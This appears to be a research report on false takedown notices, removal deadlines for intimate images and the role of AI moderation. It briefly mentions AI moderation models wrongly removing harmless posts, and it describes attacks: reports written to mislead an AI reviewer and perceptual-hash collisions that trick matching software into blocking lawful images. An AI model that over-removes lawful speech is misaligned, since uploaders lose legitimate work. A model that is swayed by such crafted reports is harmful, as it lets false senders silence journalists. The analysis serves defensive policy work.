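A false report can read like an honest mistake, so investigators usually have to infer what the sender knew from other evidence, such as signs that the company complaining doesn't exist. Most of the known cases are copyright notices sent to Google, partly because Google passes them on to Lumen, where publishers who suspect abuse can look them up. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, cites the media researcher Courtney Radsch, who complains that other platforms, such as Meta, don't make their notices public in this way.

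### Hiding criticism

On 25 March 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, reported that Clickout Media, a search-marketing company, had bought established news sites and used their good standing with Google to promote online casinos. By 30 March Google had removed the story from its results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, found the removal request in the Lumen database. Its unnamed sender claimed that the story copied a 2024 article in *The Verge* "word for word". *The Verge* hadn't complained, and its article was a different piece on a similar topic.

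Google restored the story in less than a week, by 31 March, after Press Gazette asked it for comment. A follow-up in the trade publication Search Engine Land disappeared and returned at about the same time, according to PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns*. Nobody has publicly identified the sender.

In June, Google removed a second Press Gazette article about Clickout from its search results. Ponsford's *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (2026) describes a notice from an entity called DRF Corp, which claimed that the article copied a Reddit post on an unrelated subject. The article was back by 2 July. Waugh adds that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests. Google didn't notify Press Gazette of either removal, and the magazine learned of them from search specialists who were following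 the story.

Anyone could have seen that the claim in either notice was false by comparing the two pages, but backdating is harder to catch. The sender copies a critical article onto another website, gives the copy an earlier date, and then reports the original as the infringement. A reviewer finds identical text, and the fake appears to be older. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use this technique.

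*Dark Ops Undercovered*, from Qurium's investigation of the reputation-management company Eliminalia, describes a backdated clone of a 2017 investigation by the Chilean news site CIPER. The clone appeared on another site, and in January 2020 someone used it to support a DMCA notice. Publicity doesn't always end the practice. *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*, a post from the Lumen project, counts 4,075 notices that rely on a single website, newsy24.net, which kept backdating articles after an earlier report exposed it.

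### Harming a competitor

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam over fraudulent notices targeting more than 117,000 web addresses, though it had not necessarily removed all of them (Google, 2023). The men had opened at least 65 Google accounts to send the notices, apparently to get rid of competitors who sold similar T-shirts, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024).

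Neither man responded to the lawsuit, so after more than ten months a judge granted Google a default judgment in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). Slashdot's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who 'Weaponized' DMCA Takedowns* reports that the court prohibited the men from sending false notices or creating new Google accounts. Google had also sued for damages, but it sought no money when it requested the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The men therefore lost only their access, and the rival sellers got no compensation.

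### Charging to withdraw a report

In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the entire channel of the Georgian news outlet Monitori after copyright complaints about three videos. One video showed luxury handbags belonging to a politician's wife. A complainant claimed that the videos reused his thumbnail design and images.

*‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), by OCCRP, an investigative network to which Monitori belongs, describes how a reporter posed as a customer and wrote to a man whose agency took down YouTube channels for a fee. He asked which channel she wanted to "terminate" and said his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000. He confirmed that he had taken down Monitori's channel, but said the job had come through another vendor and he didn't know the client. When the reporter revealed who she was and asked him to withdraw the complaints, he offered to do so for $380 a video, or $1,140 for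 all three. YouTube had restored the channel by 5 August.

This is only partly a case of extortion. The man named a price for undoing the damage, but he hadn't approached Monitori for money, and his original client presumably wanted the videos gone. Still, it shows how a sender could profit twice, first from the client and then from the target. A news outlet might pay the sender to withdraw the claim at once, because an uploader who sends a counter-notice may wait 10 to 14 business days.

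The case also shows that a few reports can silence someone. YouTube disables an account after three copyright strikes, so three complaints can remove every video on a channel, including those nobody complained about.

### Repeated reports during an election

The clearest recent case of mass reporting concerns Michael Carbonara, a Republican candidate for Congress in Florida. On 15 July 2026 the public radio station WLRN published a story about his connection to a Michigan data centre that was the subject of a noise lawsuit. Two days later a supposed British company, Reynolds Media Group, told Google that WLRN had stolen the story from the *Times of India*, and Google removed WLRN's story from search results.

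WLRN's *'Absolute censorship'* (2026) describes similar notices against other outlets over the next few weeks. One sender accused the website Florida Politics of copying WLRN's story, though WLRN had not authorised the complaint. Another claimed that the original work was a long, largely nonsensical page on Stanford's website that happened to contain the words "carbonara", "data" and "center". WLRN alerted Google in early August, and many of the articles returned within hours. They disappeared again hours later, on 4 August, after new notices arrived under new company names.

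WCMU, a public radio station in Michigan, had a story removed after a notice on 31 July (WCMU, 2026). Its lawyer appealed, and on 4 August Google declared the notice invalid. The next day another company sent a notice with identical wording. The lawyer suspects that Google briefly acted on this second notice and then reversed itself. By 14 August WLRN's articles were back as well. The first removal of WLRN's story had lasted about two and a half weeks.

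WCMU reports no known link between the senders and Carbonara's campaign, so the case is good evidence that someone used false reports against coverage of a politician, but not that a politician did so. The timing mattered whoever was responsible, because the primary was on 18 August. If a publisher had objected on 4 August, the day the new notices arrived, and Google had followed the DMCA's timetable for counter-notices, the ten-business-day wait would have ended on the day of the vote.

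Governments and their allies have used the same method. WLRN cites cases from Ecuador and Nicaragua, where YouTube shut down opposition-linked channels after dubious copyright complaints. Waugh reports that some of the Nicaraguan claims concerned footage of the president's speeches, and that the videos were eventually restored.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Almost all of these targets were news organisations, which had readers who noticed, reporters who could investigate and, in WCMU's case, a lawyer. A small blogger whose page drops out of search results may never learn why. The known cases therefore leave out an unknown number of successful attacks, and services are probably slower to correct wrongful removals than these cases suggest.

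YouTube's figures cover more ordinary users, though they count only the abuse its reviewers caught. YouTube defines abuse as an intentional, malicious attempt to remove a video through a likely false claim of ownership, which is close to the definition of a false report used here. YouTube says the senders include companies stifling criticism and people targeting rival creators. The table shows outcomes for videos reported between July and December 2023.

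| YouTube reporting channel | Rejected as abuse | Rejected as otherwise invalid | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% |
| Copyright Match Tool (limited access) | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% |
| Enterprise web form (limited access) | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% |

Abuse through the public form was still above 6% in 2025. The last column includes an unknown number of false reports that succeeded. The zero for the enterprise form might mean that approved companies never lie about ownership, or that reviewers trust them too much to check.

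Official-looking documents can't always be trusted either. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* cites 2016 research by law professor Eugene Volokh, who found that nearly 200 of 700 court orders submitted to Google over four years were highly suspect. Court orders are a tiny and unusual part of what Google receives, so this finding is weak evidence about removal requests in general.

### What automation changes

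Automation makes false reports cheaper. Waugh found dozens of sellers on freelance websites offering DMCA takedowns, some for as little as €20 per request. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that a business might send 1,000 automated claims and be satisfied if ten succeeded. Each successful removal would cost €2,000 at €20 per claim, but only €1 if software cut the cost of a claim to one cent.

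Lumen's *Takedowns* describes what looks like a campaign of false reports. Nine stock descriptions of allegedly copied work all first appeared on 14 February 2024. Almost 60,000 requests concerning articles about one Russian Olympian used one of these descriptions, each about equally often. This pattern is strong evidence of automation but not, on its own, of fraud, since honest film studios also send huge numbers of near-identical notices.

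Automated decisions can also make the response more predictable. Someone who discovers which wording gets a page removed can reuse it, because a program that applies fixed rules treats the same text the same way. The two Press Gazette notices, sent three months apart, shared a long passage almost word for word. The first of them and a notice in the Carbonara case both contain the words "demand the immediate removal of this infringing material from Google search results". The senders may be connected, but they could also have bought the same template or copied it from Lumen, where anyone can study a notice that worked.

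Google hasn't said whether people or software approved these notices, so they are not proof that an AI model was at fault. Repeated wording can also help the target, since a service could compare each new notice with those it has already rejected.

Other forms of abuse remain predictions, and none of the cases above is known to have involved them. A sender can use AI to reword each report so that stock phrases no longer reveal a campaign. A sender can also write a report to mislead an AI model that reads it, which matters more if no person reads it too. For the AI-generated notices that Automattic received, payment per report seems a more likely motive than silencing anyone.

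Abuse of the TAKE IT DOWN Act is also only a prediction for now. A malicious sender could claim to be the person in a lawful picture and expect the service to remove it within 48 hours. Such abuse might be harder to detect than the copyright cases, because publishers exposed most of the false notices described here, and the act doesn't require a service to notify the uploader.

### Why the law deters so few senders

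Under Section 512(f) of the DMCA, a sender has to pay damages only for *knowingly* making a material misrepresentation. *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that for over 20 years courts have required proof of what the sender actually knew. Some courts now also accept wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth.

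In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York quotes the appeals court's warning that an owner who "ignores or neglects" this duty is liable for damages. But an owner who considers fair use poorly may still avoid liability.

In September 2023, the public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three copyright notices about 15 clips of local government meetings posted by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists. YouTube removed the clips and temporarily disabled the channel, days before a local election. The journalists sued, and in 2026 the court ruled for the station. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), by EFF, the digital-rights group representing the journalists,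 says there was evidence that the station objected to the political use of its footage. The employee who sent the notices had read about fair use and watched a short video explaining it. The court considered this enough for a sincere belief that the clips infringed copyright, and held that section 512(f) of the DMCA does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". EFF plans to appeal.

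In the court's view, the station's notices were at most mistaken requests. They still took a news channel offline before an election, so a broad reading of "weapon" would include them. Requiring a sender's belief to be reasonable, as EFF wants, would help in cases like this. It would also expose more honest senders to lawsuits over a doctrine that even lawyers find difficult.

The main obstacle in the Carbonara case is finding whoever invented the companies, which neither WLRN nor WCMU's lawyer could trace. The knowledge requirement is less of an obstacle, because whoever invented the companies surely knew that the claims were false. Reynolds also claimed to represent the *Times of India*, and the DMCA's perjury clause covers only false claims to represent a copyright owner. Radsch told Waugh that, as far as she could tell, nobody had enforced the criminal penalty in any of the cases targeting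 journalists.

Even a successful lawsuit over a false notice may bring in little money. Retraction Watch's *WordPress parent company wins suit fighting false DMCA copyright claims* (2015) reports that in 2015 a court ordered the press officer of a British group, who had never responded to the lawsuit, to pay $25,084, including legal fees, for a false notice against a blogger. If one of the 34,000 notices that Tewari found had led to an award of that size, the senders would have paid an average of about 74 cents per notice.

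The TAKE IT DOWN Act deters false requests even less, because it has no equivalent of section 512(f). An uploader harmed by a false request would have to seek a remedy against the sender under another law.

### Would identity checks help?

Dias called it "bonkers" that Google doesn't check a sender's identity or whether the claim is legitimate. Radsch proposes requiring anyone who files a claim against a news outlet to provide evidence of copyright, and suggests limiting how many claims a sender can file at once.

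The law currently requires more of the person who objects than of the person who complains. A complainant can use a made-up name, but an uploader who sends a counter-notice must give an address, and the complainant receives the full document, including that address. A journalist who reports on a violent or powerful person may reasonably prefer to leave the article offline.

Checks would probably have stopped the crudest notices, since Reynolds Media Group would have had trouble proving that it existed, let alone that it represented an Indian newspaper. They would do less against professionals. Qurium found that Eliminalia had falsely registered other people's articles in its own name with a copyright registry, so it could have produced a certificate. The man who took down Monitori's channel could have shown his own passport without identifying his client. Limits on volume would also need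 identity checks, because senders could otherwise get around them by opening more accounts. The two men in Vietnam targeted an average of 1,800 addresses per account, so with a limit of 100 they would have needed about 1,170 accounts instead of 65, which would have been inconvenient but not impossible.

YouTube's low abuse rates for its restricted tools are weaker evidence for vetting than they may appear. YouTube gives those tools to organisations and creators with an established need for them, who would probably have behaved better than the general public on an open form too. Vetting also doesn't suit urgent one-off requests, such as those from a woman who finds an intimate image of herself online and can't wait for approval to use a tool for frequent senders.

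An identity check could harm a victim who reports an intimate picture of herself. She might have to send a passport to the website displaying the picture, which would give its staff her legal name and address too. A teenager may have no suitable document. Judging senders by their past record also puts victims at a disadvantage, because most victims of this kind of abuse are reporting for the first time. Google told Press Gazette that the vast majority of its DMCA removals come from reporters with a proven record of valid requests. X's demand for official identification may also be one reason why every nudity report failed in the audit by Li and colleagues.

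Checks are much easier to justify for companies that claim copyright than for people who report intimate images of themselves. A company can prove its existence and authority once and reuse the proof, and a day's delay will seldom do it lasting damage. If a service needs to verify a person who reports an intimate image, it could hide the image first and verify the person afterwards, though this would also hide some lawful images for a while.

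A fixed penalty for each knowingly false report would spare the target from having to prove a financial loss, which is hard when a news story was missing from search results for four days. The penalty wouldn't apply to a victim who misunderstood the law, but people who aren't sure of their rights may miss the word "knowingly" and be deterred from reporting. Heldt had the same worry about the warning on Facebook's NetzDG form. A fixed penalty also wouldn't deter senders who can't be found, so it would work best alongside identity checks for commercial claims.

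## Do short deadlines help the people they are meant to protect?

Short deadlines are meant to help people such as a woman whose former partner has posted a private video of her. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that nearly all victims of this kind of abuse suffer severe distress and that around half contemplate suicide. The main danger for them is that the material stays up, and a late removal can be almost as bad as none. There is good evidence that services without a fixed deadline have often been slow, but only indirect evidence that a limit in hours would make them faster.

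### How long reported images stay online

For years, copyright notices were one of the few legal tools for getting an intimate image removed. Li and colleagues, who also audited X, collected more than 54,000 DMCA copyright notices about such images from the Lumen archive, covering over 85 million web addresses. Most came from performers or their representatives, who wanted to protect images they sell. Only about 2,000 concerned private images that someone had published without consent or recorded illegally.

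To measure speed, the researchers followed a much smaller set of recent reports. Every day a program checked whether each reported page still loaded and whether Google still listed it. More than half of the addresses in non-commercial reports disappeared from Google's results within 48 hours. But the median page took over 45 days to disappear from its host website, and only 5.39% of pages disappeared within 48 hours.

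Thirteen domains stood out as the worst in non-commercial reports. Twelve of them were outside the 2,500 most visited sites in their country rankings, but each of the 13 drew between 1.6 million and 55 million visits a month. Ten had a way to submit a copyright complaint, though nobody knows whether anyone read the complaints.

The 45 days doesn't measure how long hosts took to answer a request, because the reports about these small sites went to Google and the archive doesn't show whether the senders also wrote to the host. Some hosts may never have heard about the complaint, while others may have refused weeks earlier, since people often turn to Google as a last resort. Where a host had already refused, the true delay was longer. The sample was also small. The study's first version followed only 50 non-commercial reports, and the share of their pages still online fell from 95% to 64% in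 a single day, probably because one or two sites removed many pages at once.

The DMCA sets no limit in hours for Google or for American hosts, so deadlines can't explain why Google was so much faster. Google has staff, software and a legal reason to respond, whereas a small site may have none of these, especially outside the United States. Li and colleagues call for new laws that shorten the time to removal and that regulators can enforce against small sites as well as large ones. Their data support the call for enforcement against sites of all sizes better than the call for faster removal.

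### How exposure grows with delay

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined content that large platforms removed in 2024 on the grounds that it was illegal. The data came from a public database of moderation decisions that platforms must file under the EU's Digital Services Act. The average time from posting to removal was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

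These averages cover very different material. Copyright cases made up 92% of YouTube's records, so its 286-day average is weak evidence about intimate images. TikTok averaged 6 days for intimate images shared without consent, and the study gives no such figure for the other platforms. The audit also covers only a small and possibly unusual share of what platforms remove, because they attribute more than 99% of their decisions to their own rules rather than the law, much as they did under NetzDG.

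Nobody can ethically let illegal posts spread in order to count the viewers, so Truong and colleagues built a simulation. It contains 10,006 accounts connected by follower relationships taken from Twitter. At each step an account can post something new, reshare an item from its feed or do nothing, and it prefers to reshare items that are recent, popular and appealing. A small share of the posts are illegal. The simulated platform removes each of these with the same probability at every step, however old the post is. If τ is the average time to removal, the share of illegal posts still online after time t is

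e^(−t/τ)

With an average of one day, for example, 37% of illegal posts are still online after a day and 14% after two.

When the average delay was below nine hours, removal cut the views of illegal posts, and the number of people who saw any, by roughly 95% or more compared with no removal. With an average delay of one day, the reduction was only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount of illegal material in people's feeds.

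The simulation's exact figures depend on the strong assumptions that illegal posts are exactly as appealing as lawful ones and that people see only what the accounts they follow have shared. If illegal posts are more engaging than average, the simulation understates the harm caused by delay.

It also counts every viewer equally. For the woman in the video, one view by her employer may matter more than a thousand by strangers. A page that appears whenever someone searches for her name can keep hurting her for years after it has stopped appearing in people's feeds, so removing it on day 47 can still help her.

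The simulation measures delay from when someone posts the material, but a legal deadline starts only when someone reports it. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms already claim a median response time of less than 24 hours after a report. Much of the delay they measured therefore probably came before anyone reported the material, and a shorter deadline wouldn't reduce that part.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act since May 2026

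The 48-hour duty to remove intimate images took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces it, opened a complaints website the same day and published guidance for victims and businesses. The FTC (2026) announced that its chairman had written to 15 companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok, X and Apple, to remind them of the date. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the agency had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the first wave of letters went to community forums, image-sharing services and companies that host other people's websites. This matters because most images in the copyright study were on small sites.

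In September the FTC asked people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to complain if a platform had neither removed an image nor replied within 48 hours. No lawsuit or fine under the removal duty seems to have become public by early December, though the agency could be investigating privately.

Prosecutors have also seized some sites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports seizures in June, and the US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes the seizure of two more sites in October. A seizure takes a whole site offline without a victim having to report each picture. But seizures are a form of criminal enforcement, so they aren't evidence about the 48-hour rule.

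Closing one site may not reduce the supply for long. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, announced its closure within a week of the bill passing the House of Representatives in April 2025, and blamed a service provider that had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) recounts these events, but it appeared before the removal duty applied, so it can't show the duty's effects.

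Early checks of the new rule looked mainly at whether platforms had reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes the publication's three reviews of reporting procedures at 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May, which found reporting mechanisms by the deadline. Finding out whether platforms act on reports within 48 hours would take test reports like those in the audit of X.

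For *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard paper from June 2026, Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the reporting process at seven services between February and May, mostly before the duty applied. Its summary states that most platforms favour keeping reported images visible, but the detailed findings are less clear-cut. TikTok and X told users that a reported image would disappear from the reporter's own feed but stay visible to everyone else. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Reddit and Google Search didn't say what happened to an image during the review. None of the seven gave victims a clear timeline, so a legal limit of 48 hours should be a real improvement in that respect.

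There are apparently no public counts yet of requests made under the Act, no rejection rates and no documented wrongful removals. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish any of these. The nearest substitutes are older figures that Harlan and colleagues collected from the companies' own reports:

| Platform and period | Type of report or decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X, July to December 2024 | 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity | Not given |
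| Reddit, January to June 2025 | 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media | Reddit acted on 49.7% |
| Meta, October to December 2025 | 894,000 appeals over adult nudity and sexual activity | Meta restored 750,000 items |

The requests Reddit rejected could have been mistakes, false reports, duplicates or reports of genuine abuse that it failed to recognise. Meta restored 84% of the appealed items, which suggests that platforms often misjudge nudity. But the 84% isn't an error rate for victims' requests, because the restored items include pictures that nobody had reported as non-consensual, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

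Reddit's count, about 760 reports a day, also gives some idea of whether people could do this work within 48 hours. If each report took ten minutes, 16 reviewers on duty every day could read them all. Requests have probably increased since the law took effect, and a surge in false reports could overwhelm a team of that size. But a large platform can't easily argue that it gets too many reports of intimate images for people to review, as it can with copyright claims.

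### India's two-hour and three-hour rules

India has much shorter limits, and there is even less public evidence about whether they help victims. There seem to be no published figures on how many complaints services receive under the two-hour rule, which covers intimate images and impersonation, or how many they reject or wrongly grant.

This is a pity, because the rule could have been an unusually good test. Indian services already had to act on such complaints within 24 hours, and the 2026 amendment cut the limit to two hours. If platforms published their removal times and error rates from before and after February, researchers could study the effect of shortening a deadline where an enforceable duty already existed.

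The available numbers mostly concern official orders. Meta alone restricted far more items in the first half of 2026 than Indian agencies reported to all platforms between March and July. The periods differ and the agencies' count may omit court orders, but agencies could hardly have listed most of Meta's items one by one. This supports Meta's explanation that most of the items were copies its software had found, though it doesn't show whether the copies were identical. The amendment shortened the deadline for orders and made automated tools compulsory at the same time, so the three-hour limit alone may not explain the jump in Meta's restrictions.

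The court challenges in Punjab and Haryana and in Delhi are also about official power rather than intimate images, and neither court has yet decided whether two or three hours is too short.

### Where the advocates disagree

Few people defend publishing someone's intimate pictures without consent. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, describes the moral and legal consensus against this as firmer than in other disputes about deepfakes. Victims' advocates and free-expression groups mainly disagree about how much a service should have to find out before it removes a picture.

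Advocates of short deadlines argue that a service can restore a lawful picture after two days, but can't make people forget an intimate one or delete their saved copies. Platforms have also often failed to respond voluntarily. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic-abuse charity, in which more than half of those who had reported intimate images to a platform received no response. In the same study, 41% had reported content more than three times to try to get one. With a fixed deadline, a victim knows when she can complain to a regulator. If the law only requires services to act "promptly", she has to argue about what that means while the image stays up.

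Harlan and colleagues would go further than the Act. They want platforms to remove an image as soon as someone states that it shows them without their consent, verify the claim afterwards, and offer the uploader a strong appeal. (Crockett has advised StopNCII, a service for blocking intimate images, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for victims.)

Free-expression groups can accept all of this about genuine victims and still object to the procedure. When a request arrives, the service doesn't know whether the sender is a victim. A rule that treats every sender as one also gives power to a politician who wants a photograph removed, or to someone who wants to ruin an adult performer's business. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the removal system may cover more material than the Act's criminal ban. The platforms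 most likely to obey are mainstream ones that host a great deal of lawful speech, while a site devoted to humiliating women may ignore the request. If so, wrongful removals would be concentrated on the mainstream platforms, where victims needed the law least.

The two camps overlap more than this suggests, because a law can be both too weak for victims and too risky for other users. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative itself warned that the Act is "highly susceptible to abuse" because it has no safeguards against false complaints. It also objected that people whose lawful material is removed may have no remedy, and that the Act excludes sites that mainly publish content they select themselves. In *The Take It Down Act Is US Law*, Branum (2025) finds the requirements so ambiguous that companies have wide latitude in how they comply.

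For plainly sexual images, the advocates seem to have the better argument about speed, since a wrongful removal is much easier to undo than the harm of leaving an image up. The critics seem right about safeguards, because neither a penalty for knowingly false reports nor a right of appeal for uploaders would delay the first removal. Unlike the right of appeal, though, a penalty might deter some victims from reporting.

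Some of the dispute would disappear if services hid reported images while reviewing them. Li and colleagues suggest such an intermediate status, and Truong and colleagues propose reducing the visibility of doubtful posts while they are carefully assessed. Once an image is hidden, further delay hurts the uploader instead of the victim, so a time limit on the review would protect lawful speech. However, a false report would also hide an image immediately, at least until the review ended.

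### Deadline, duty or copies?

The next table compares the total time an image would stay online in some hypothetical cases. The last column uses the copyright study's 45-day median as a rough stand-in for a host that no law effectively reaches.

| When the victim reports the image | Removed 2 hours later | Removed 48 hours later | Removed 45 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after posting | 3 hours | 2 days and 1 hour | about 45 days |
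| 1 week after posting | 7 days and 2 hours | 9 days | 52 days |
| 30 days after posting | 30 days and 2 hours | 32 days | 75 days |

Getting such a host to act within 48 hours saves 43 days in every row, and cutting the limit from 48 hours to two hours saves less than two more days. An enforceable duty to act therefore probably matters more than the exact number of hours. The audit of X supports this, since copyright notices got content removed there within about a day without any fixed time limit.

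The first row is the exception. Li and colleagues cite research in which information online reached saturation within 30 hours and popular Twitter hashtags lost attention after 17 hours. If an image spreads that quickly, a platform could meet the 48-hour deadline but still remove the image after most of its eventual viewers had seen it. A two-hour deadline could spare a victim who finds the image early most of that exposure. This is a good reason to hide such images quickly, but a weaker reason to apply the same limit to material that is hard to judge and spreads slowly.

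A deadline also applies only to copies that someone has found. Suppose ten services each host a copy of an image and the victim finds four of them. Shortening the limit from 48 hours to two saves at most 46 hours on each of those four and nothing on the other six. She also has to keep searching for pictures of her own abuse, and Harlan and colleagues warn that her searches can make the pictures more prominent.

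StopNCII, run by a British charity, is meant to spare victims some of this. A victim's device computes a hash of her image, and only the hash goes to participating platforms, which can block matching uploads. Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X take part. Meta has said it will also contribute hashes of images it has verified and removed, and the FTC's guidance encourages other companies to consider sharing theirs. One report could protect a victim on several platforms, including ones where nobody has posted the image yet. But if a platform removed an image by mistake, sharing its hash would spread the mistake to other platforms.

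Hash sharing doesn't cover small sites that don't take part, where the copyright study found much of the problem. It can also miss edited videos and new AI-made variants, and a victim can't submit an image she doesn't have. When a site ignores every request, search engines may be the most useful place to complain. They can't delete the page, but they can make it much harder for an employer or a relative to find by searching her name.

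## Which parts of the work can AI systems do well, and where do they fail?

Current AI models are well suited to the reading in removal work, such as comparing two pages or applying a written rule to a post. They are much less helpful when the answer depends on facts that are in neither the request nor the post, such as whether a woman agreed to have a picture published. Most public accuracy figures come from the companies themselves and concern their own rules, so they are only indirect evidence about legal removal requests.

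### How much of the work AI already does

Meta has said the most about its plans. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on contractors such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. Meta was testing tools built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes the 90% as the share of review requests, not of staff, that LLMs would handle for some types of content by the end of the year.

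Meta (2026) says people will still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report, adds that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals. But few uploaders appeal, so these reviewers would see only a small share of the AI's mistakes.

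TikTok is also moving to "AI-first moderation", according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). The company cut trust and safety staff for the second year running (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, The Straits Times, 2026). *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (Malinga, 2026) reports that TikTok removed 1.13 million videos in South Africa in the last quarter of 2025, 98.4% of them within 24 hours of posting and 99.9% before any user had reported them. These figures show that the system is fast, but they don't measure how many of the removals were correct.

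X told users in May 2026 that it had invested in automation and outside partners to deal with known intimate images, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*.

None of these figures separates legal removal requests from ordinary moderation. The same systems probably decide many legal complaints, because a platform that checks its own rules first, as most did under NetzDG, may never assess whether the content is illegal. Outsiders know even less about how platforms handle copyright requests, since Google hasn't said how it came to approve the false notices against Press Gazette.

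### Checking forms and matching copies

Ordinary software can check whether every box in a form is filled in, and an LLM could also catch defects that this check misses. Many copyright notices in the Berkeley sample pointed to a page of search results. If such a page listed forty works, a model could open it and send the sender a request to specify which one they meant. It could also flag a request about *Girls* that points to an episode of *New Girl*. These tasks need no legal judgement, and a current model should get nearly all of them right, though Meta's published figures don't cover them.

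A program can find copies of a picture without an LLM by comparing perceptual hashes, but people can deliberately defeat this method. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier studies in which researchers made small changes to a picture so that its hash no longer matched, or changed one picture until it had the same hash as another. Both attacks worked on PDQ, the hash used by Take It Down, a service for removing sexual pictures of people under 18. The service is separate from the Take It Down Act.

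Someone could use the second attack to make a false report by altering a real intimate picture until its hash matched that of a politician's campaign photograph, then reporting the altered picture. A reviewer who looked at it would rightly remove it, and the matching program would then block the campaign photograph. None of the false reports described earlier is known to have worked this way.

A model that compared the two pictures directly would spot the difference immediately, but only if the service had the original. Take It Down never receives the original because, like StopNCII, it collects only hashes.

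A service that deletes victims' pictures but keeps the hashes still holds sensitive material, because a hash can reveal some of a person's features. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image-generating network on 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. Given only a hash, the network produced a rough portrait with identifiable features such as hair colour and face shape.

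### Applying a written rule

Meta's best published result is for posts that solicit sex from adults. In early tests, its new systems caught twice as many violations as the review teams and had an error rate more than 60% lower. The number of wrongful removals would fall by a smaller percentage, because the systems remove more posts. For example, if review teams wrongly removed ten of 100 posts, an AI system that found twice as many real violations, with 4% of its removals wrong, would remove about 188 posts, seven or eight of them wrongly.

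Across Meta's policies more generally, the advantage looks smaller. The Decoder reports Meta's claim that since March its LLMs have made 13% fewer errors than people while catching 10% more violations. If people got 10% of decisions wrong, for example, the models would get 8.7% wrong. Employees are less satisfied, and one told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout.

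A model's measured accuracy depends on who decided what counted as an error. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. If those reviewers tended to remove doubtful posts, the models will have learned to do the same, and a test scored against similar decisions would count those removals as correct. Appeal decisions are a better source than first decisions because the posts have been reviewed twice, but they cover only posts whose uploaders objected.

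Criminal law is harder to apply than a company's own rules, because the company can't reword a law such as the German offence of insult until its reviewers agree on what it means. When courts disagree about a type of case, there may be no correct answer to test a model against.

### Parody, news and fair use

Older moderation software sorts posts into fixed categories and often fails on satire. LLMs are supposed to do better, and in some cases they very likely do. When Twitter suspended *Titanic* in 2018, a reviewer or filter needed to recognize that *Titanic* is a satirical magazine, which any current LLM could recognize. The same joke from an account with 40 followers would be harder to judge, because the model would have only the text and perhaps a few older posts as evidence. Meta's figures include no separate error rate for satire or news.

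Fair use also often depends on facts outside the post. The law students at Berkeley lacked the information for a full analysis, and a model reading the same pages would lack it too.

### Reading time and fact-finding time

The table lists some questions a compliance agent might face, sorted by where the answer can be found. The last column is a judgement based on the cases described so far.

| Question | Where the answer is | Can reading the request and the post settle it? |
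|---|---|---|
| Does the request identify the work and the page? | The request | Yes |
| Is the page a copy of that work? | The page and the work | Usually, if the service can see both |
| Is the post a parody or a news report? | The post, the account and recent events | Often |
| Which of two identical articles came first? | Web archives, publishers' records | No, but a search might |
| Does the company that complained exist? | Company registers | No, but a search might |
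| Did the uploader have a licence? | The owner and the uploader | No |
| Did the woman agree to publication? | The woman and the uploader | No |

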